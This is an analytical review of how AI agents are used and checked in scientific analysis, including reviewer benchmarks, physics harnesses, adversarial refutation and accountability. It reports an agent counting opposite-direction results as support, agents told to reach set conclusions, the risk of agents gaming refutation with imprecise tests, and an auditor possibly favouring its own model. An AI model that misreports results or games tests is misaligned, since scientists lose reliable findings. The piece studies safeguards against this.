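Brain Researcher's automated review missed an important error. A collaborator wanted to know whether people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. The system ran 480 versions of the analysis. After a server fault, it fell back on a general coding agent, which counted every significant result as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. This made support appear almost universal. A human noticed the problem after looking at the code, the outputs and a plot of the results.

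After the correction, 12 of 24 distinct comparisons supported the hypothesis. Every comparison that used either of two common measures of correlation supported it, and none that used either of two other measures of dependence did. Support for the hypothesis therefore depends on how researchers define a connection, which reporting only "50% support" would have hidden. The team then added a rule that checks the direction of an effect.

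Chen and colleagues tested the improved reviewer on 16 invalid analyses, and it accepted none. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 19%. The team also built the test after adding the new rule, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewer would catch kinds of error that nobody had thought of. A better test would have outsiders plant errors in real analyses.

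*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a more modular approach for particle physics. A harness is the software around a language model that manages its tools, memory and records. Under the proposal, experts would validate each well-established calculation and give it a version number, and agents would call it instead of rewriting it. Agents would still write new code for methods that are changing.

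Software can reject a call with a missing input or a physically impossible value, but Menzo and colleagues stress that passing such checks doesn't make the science valid. Two correct calculations can also give a wrong answer when combined, for example if one produces energies in MeV and the next expects GeV. They therefore suggest attaching a machine-readable "scientific contract" to each calculation, listing its units, reference frame, approximations and range of validity. Whenever one calculation feeds into another, software would classify the pair as compatible, convertible, incompatible or unresolved. No shared system of this kind exists yet for particle-physics agents, and it would catch only mismatches in properties that someone had declared.

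If two groups use the same version of a shared calculation, they also share any bugs it has, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An important result should be tested at least once with a separately written implementation.

Hammad and Nojiri's July paper focuses on unstated assumptions. Before any code is written, one agent in their system picks out up to three ambiguous phrases in the request and offers two readings of each. After the code has run, another agent traces every requested quantity back through the program to the data, and a third compares this trace with the request. For the faulty Higgs program, a correct trace would show that the angle came from one tau and one jet, so a physicist could spot the mistake without reading the whole program.

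The examples cover only five collider analyses. The agent that writes the trace can also make mistakes, so a person should compare the trace with the code for the quantities that matter most. The system cannot detect a mistake in the request itself, because code that repeats the mistake will match the request.

### Trying to refute the claim first

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) proposes that any claim based on an agent's analysis of existing data should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run checks that ought to fail if the result came from confounding, biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require code that runs, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

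Serious attempts to refute a finding used to take weeks, and researchers under pressure to publish had little reason to make them. Agents can now produce plausible findings quickly, but they can make many attempts at refutation just as quickly, so researchers have less excuse for leaving them out.

To show how easily agents produce conflicting findings, Fa and Culjak gave two of them the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods. These are their results, converted to the same units:

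| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The second interval contains the first estimate, so the numbers are compatible even though the reports sound contradictory. The agent told to find no link used an analysis whose interval was about 2.4 times as wide. It showed only that this analysis couldn't detect the link, not that the link is absent.

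A weakness in the proposal is that an agent rewarded for refuting claims can succeed by choosing tests too imprecise to detect a real effect, just as an agent rewarded for discoveries can succeed by choosing tests that happen to give a positive result. The agent should therefore state in advance what result would count against the claim, and show that its test could have detected an effect of the claimed size.

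Running many checks also produces false alarms. If a claim is true and each of ten independent checks wrongly fails 5% of the time, at least one will fail in about 40% of cases. Readers need to see all the checks, including those the claim passed.

The opposite danger is that an agent keeps testing a false claim until a test happens to support it. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system by Kexin Huang and colleagues, which addresses this by converting p-values into e-values. An e-value measures the evidence against the assumption of no effect, and averages at most 1 when that assumption is true. If each test is valid given the earlier ones, an agent can multiply their e-values and accept the claim once the product reaches 20. The chance of accepting a claim when there is no effect is then at most 5%, however many tests the agent runs. In a comparison, POPPER did about as well as PhD-level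 bioinformaticians in much less time.

That guarantee doesn't ensure that a test is relevant. In one of POPPER's false positives, the agent found a significant association between genetic variants and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and took it as evidence of regulation that didn't exist. POPPER has so far worked only with existing data, and Fa and Culjak say real progress requires new experiments designed to tell rival explanations apart. Until such experiments are done, they would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses.

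Existing data can still be enough to discredit a claim. Gao and Xiao's placebo test did this to a claim in one management paper, and a test that strong is worth running before anyone pays for an experiment.

Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that wrote the analysis can also critique it. A different model would be safer, because the original agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. It also helps to check whether the critic tested anything. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a way to label each step in an agent's record as a hypothesis, a test, evidence or routine work. A reviewer could use these labels to see whether the agent looked for evidence against its hypothesis.

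### Can AI reviewers judge research?

An AI reviewer can be good at finding specific errors and still be poor at deciding whether a study is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested the second ability by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

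Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues report that every other model they tested was within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. General progress in AI evidently hasn't brought a matching improvement on this task.

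Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% human agreement using only pairs where a researcher felt confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Before the researchers discussed the proposals and before this filtering, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% is also an indirect estimate, because it combines scores from researchers who may each have read only one of the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

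Models did better when the proposals addressed different questions, and Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of 74 such pairs. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the models had little room to reason and no web search. More time might change both scores.

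These were proposals for AI safety research, with no data or code to inspect, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model can find a bug in a finished genomics pipeline. But they do suggest that scientists shouldn't let a model decide alone which of several research plans to pursue.

A good benchmark needs an independent standard. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the standard. The reviewers had read full papers with results, while a model is given only the plan, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

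*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) compares ten models in six disciplines and finds that tools for looking up publication data generally improve the models' judgement. However, the benchmark scores models against an index that is also calculated from publication data. If the tools draw on some of the same information, a model could score well by looking up how a paper was received, which is impossible for a new idea.

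AI reviewers are more useful when asked a narrow question whose answer someone can verify, such as whether the regression formula matches the plan, than when asked whether a paper is good. For example, JFC's agent reviewers could point to the faulty treatment of uncertainties in the Lund jet plane draft. A general verdict of "sound" is much weaker evidence. GPT-6.1-Sol gave that verdict to nearly all the minimum-wage analyses that other agents had selected partly for their small p-values, and the auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study may have favoured analyses by its own model.

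### Who checks what, and who answers for the result

Google DeepMind's discussion, based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes a growing gap between how fast agents can produce ideas and how fast laboratories can test them. Agents take minutes, but cells still take days to grow and laboratories have limited time. The discussion recommends public spending on experimental facilities and automated laboratories, and letting peer reviewers use agents, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. It also suggests that authors publish short records of the prompts and outputs behind their main insights. Another recommendation, that governments fund wider access to agents, would benefit Google, which develops them. But the call for more experiments is hard to dismiss as self-interest, since Fa and Culjak, who are critical of how scientists use agents, also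 call for more experiments.

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. The scientists wanted help with large datasets, code and paperwork. To trust an agent, they wanted to know which sources it had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and what information it had accessed. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The interviewees came from an existing network and can't represent all scientists, but their requests are specific enough to turn into tests. For instance, a test could record whether an agent opened files outside its assigned folder, even if its final answer was correct.

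Ai2 holds that a scientist who delegates a task remains responsible for how it is done. This is the only workable rule at present, because an agent can't correct the published record, answer a colleague's complaint or lose its reputation. Before a paper is published, at least one of its authors should therefore be able to explain why they chose the method and which result would have changed their minds.

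The authors can delegate checks and still be responsible for the work, and some checks are better done by others. Agents can rerun code, compare it with the plan and test it on hundreds of null datasets. A specialist should read the code for the main result and look for missing alternatives, as the person who caught the sign error did. Someone with no stake in the outcome should hold the final test data and decide when to release them. In a small laboratory, this could be a colleague from a neighbouring group.

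These checks depend on people who still know how to do the analysis. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Google DeepMind suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without agents, so that new scientists develop their own judgement before they have to assess an agent's.
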